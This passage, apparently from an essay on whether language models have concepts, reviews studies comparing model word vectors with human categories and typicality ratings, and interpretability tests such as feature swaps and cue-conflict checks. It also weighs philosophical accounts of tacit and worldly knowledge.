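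The experiments on Claude show that certain states affect its answers, but they don't show whether the model groups things as people do. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested this with 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

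The researchers took vectors for these words from more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They used an algorithm called k-means to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, putting nearby vectors in the same group. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55.

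This match is clear evidence that the vectors carry information about human categories, but a model doesn't need to be large or recent to achieve it. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, did about as well as modern models. Few people would say that a fixed list of word vectors has concepts. The match shows mainly that the way people use words reflects how they classify things.

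The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the vector for each item, such as "robin", was to the vector for its category, such as "bird", and compared the resulting order with people's typicality ratings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, most models scored below 0.2, and BERT scored 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best were worse than other layers at capturing typicality.

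Shani and colleagues conclude that language models lose the fine distinctions that make human categories useful, but this is a stronger claim than their measurements support. Many of the low scores come from the input vectors, which the model has not yet processed. A model could also rank a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin when asked, even if its vectors for the words were very close. The study excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method required access to internal vectors.

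The researchers also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do. Their score for a way of grouping things is

L = I + D,

and lower is better. I is the number of bits of information that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is, and D is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group. For example, dividing eight animals into two groups of four narrows the possibilities from eight to four, so I is 1 bit. Putting each animal in its own group gives 3 bits, but then there is no spread and D is 0.

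The groups formed from models' vectors had lower scores than the human categories. But k-means is designed to minimize the spread within groups, which gives it a built-in advantage on this measure. A biologist's correct classification would probably score worse than the k-means groups too. Shani and colleagues themselves found no correlation between a model's L score and its performance on the MMLU exam questions.

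### What a feature for "bear" might really track

Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the passages that activate it most strongly, which can make the feature seem more specific than it is. Suppose one passage in 10,000 is about bears, and a feature is active in 95% of those passages and 0.1% of the rest. In a million passages, it would be active in 95 of the 100 about bears and in about 1,000 of the others, so more than 90% of the passages that activated it would not be about bears. But if the passages about bears activated it most strongly, the top 20 could all be about bears.

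The feature might also track "bear or large mammal in a story", which is the disjunction problem again. A cue-conflict test would help, as it did with the pigeons. Researchers could check whether the feature is active for a moose in a fairy tale and for a bear in a park ranger's incident report. They could also swap it for the corresponding wolf feature and see whether the model then describes the animal as belonging to a pack. If the original feature represented large mammals in general, the swap should not change the model's answer in this way.

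The Jacobian lens labels each direction with a token from the model's own vocabulary, so researchers don't have to guess a name. But a single direction for the token "bear" may cover the animal, the verb in "bear the cost", and an investor who expects prices to fall. The basic lens also has no direction for anything that takes several tokens to write, which might include "grizzly bear".

Methods like these can find similar states in animals, including some that few people would credit with concepts. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to small dark objects moving across its view, and suggested that these might be bug detectors. If stimulating the fibres made a frog snap at empty air, the intervention would be successful, but it wouldn't show that the frog had a concept of a bug, because the fibres' activity might only trigger a snap.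 The swap from France to China is better evidence of a concept because it changed the answers to different questions in different ways.

A sharp boundary between categories isn't proof of a concept either. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As they changed the proportions, the model's state shifted gradually in the early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the network it switched abruptly from one country to the other. In 2001, David Freedman and colleagues found cells in monkeys' brains that behaved rather similarly with computer-generated blends of cats and dogs. Many of these cells responded mainly to which side of the boundary an image fell on. But the monkeys had learned to sort the images for a reward, so the same doubts apply as with other animals trained to sort pictures.

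### What kind of mechanism counts as knowledge?

The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge by what a system must have inside it. Goddu, Noë and Thompson describe and reject this proposal in *LLMs don't know anything*. Yildirim and Paul think language models gain "instrumental knowledge" by learning the structure of the tasks they perform. People also have "worldly" knowledge, and Yildirim and Paul think models might have some too, if what they learn about their tasks reflects things and causal processes in the world. A horse could have some worldly knowledge of bears without any words, if it had an internal model of where bears go and what they do.

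A language model needs only one stored fact to answer that spiders have eight legs, so this answer doesn't show that it has a model of spiders. A better test would use a story in which the wind carries the smell of a campsite towards a bear. Researchers could change the language model's internal state so that it represents the wind as blowing away from the bear, then ask what happens next. If the language model represents the causes in the story, it should no longer predict that the bear will come, but it should still predict that the campers will eat dinner. Its answers should also be different if the bear can see the campsite. There would be no reason to expect these responses from a language model that had only learned that bears appear in stories about camping.

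Goddu and colleagues object that Yildirim and Paul treat language models as agents when they are only models. They also reject Yildirim and Paul's treatment of causal understanding. The first objection is somewhat persuasive. A computer model of the weather has internal states that stand for storms, and changing those states changes the forecast, but nobody thinks the model knows what a storm is. If having a concept requires being an agent, no experiment on internal states alone could show that a language model has one. But the objection then requires an account of agency that excludes language models without excluding animals.

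Budding, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have a more modest kind of knowledge, tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies denied that neural networks could have it. One of his conditions, causal systematicity, is roughly that if a system's answers follow a pattern because of something it knows, a single internal state or mechanism must be responsible for all of those answers. A system with a separate stored answer for each question about France would fail this condition, as Block's machine does.

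The swap from France to China is a suitable test for a common state, because the experimenters make the same change each time and look for different effects. By this standard, the evidence is fairly good for countries and weak for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers through some other mechanism, or represent them in a way that the directions for number words don't capture.
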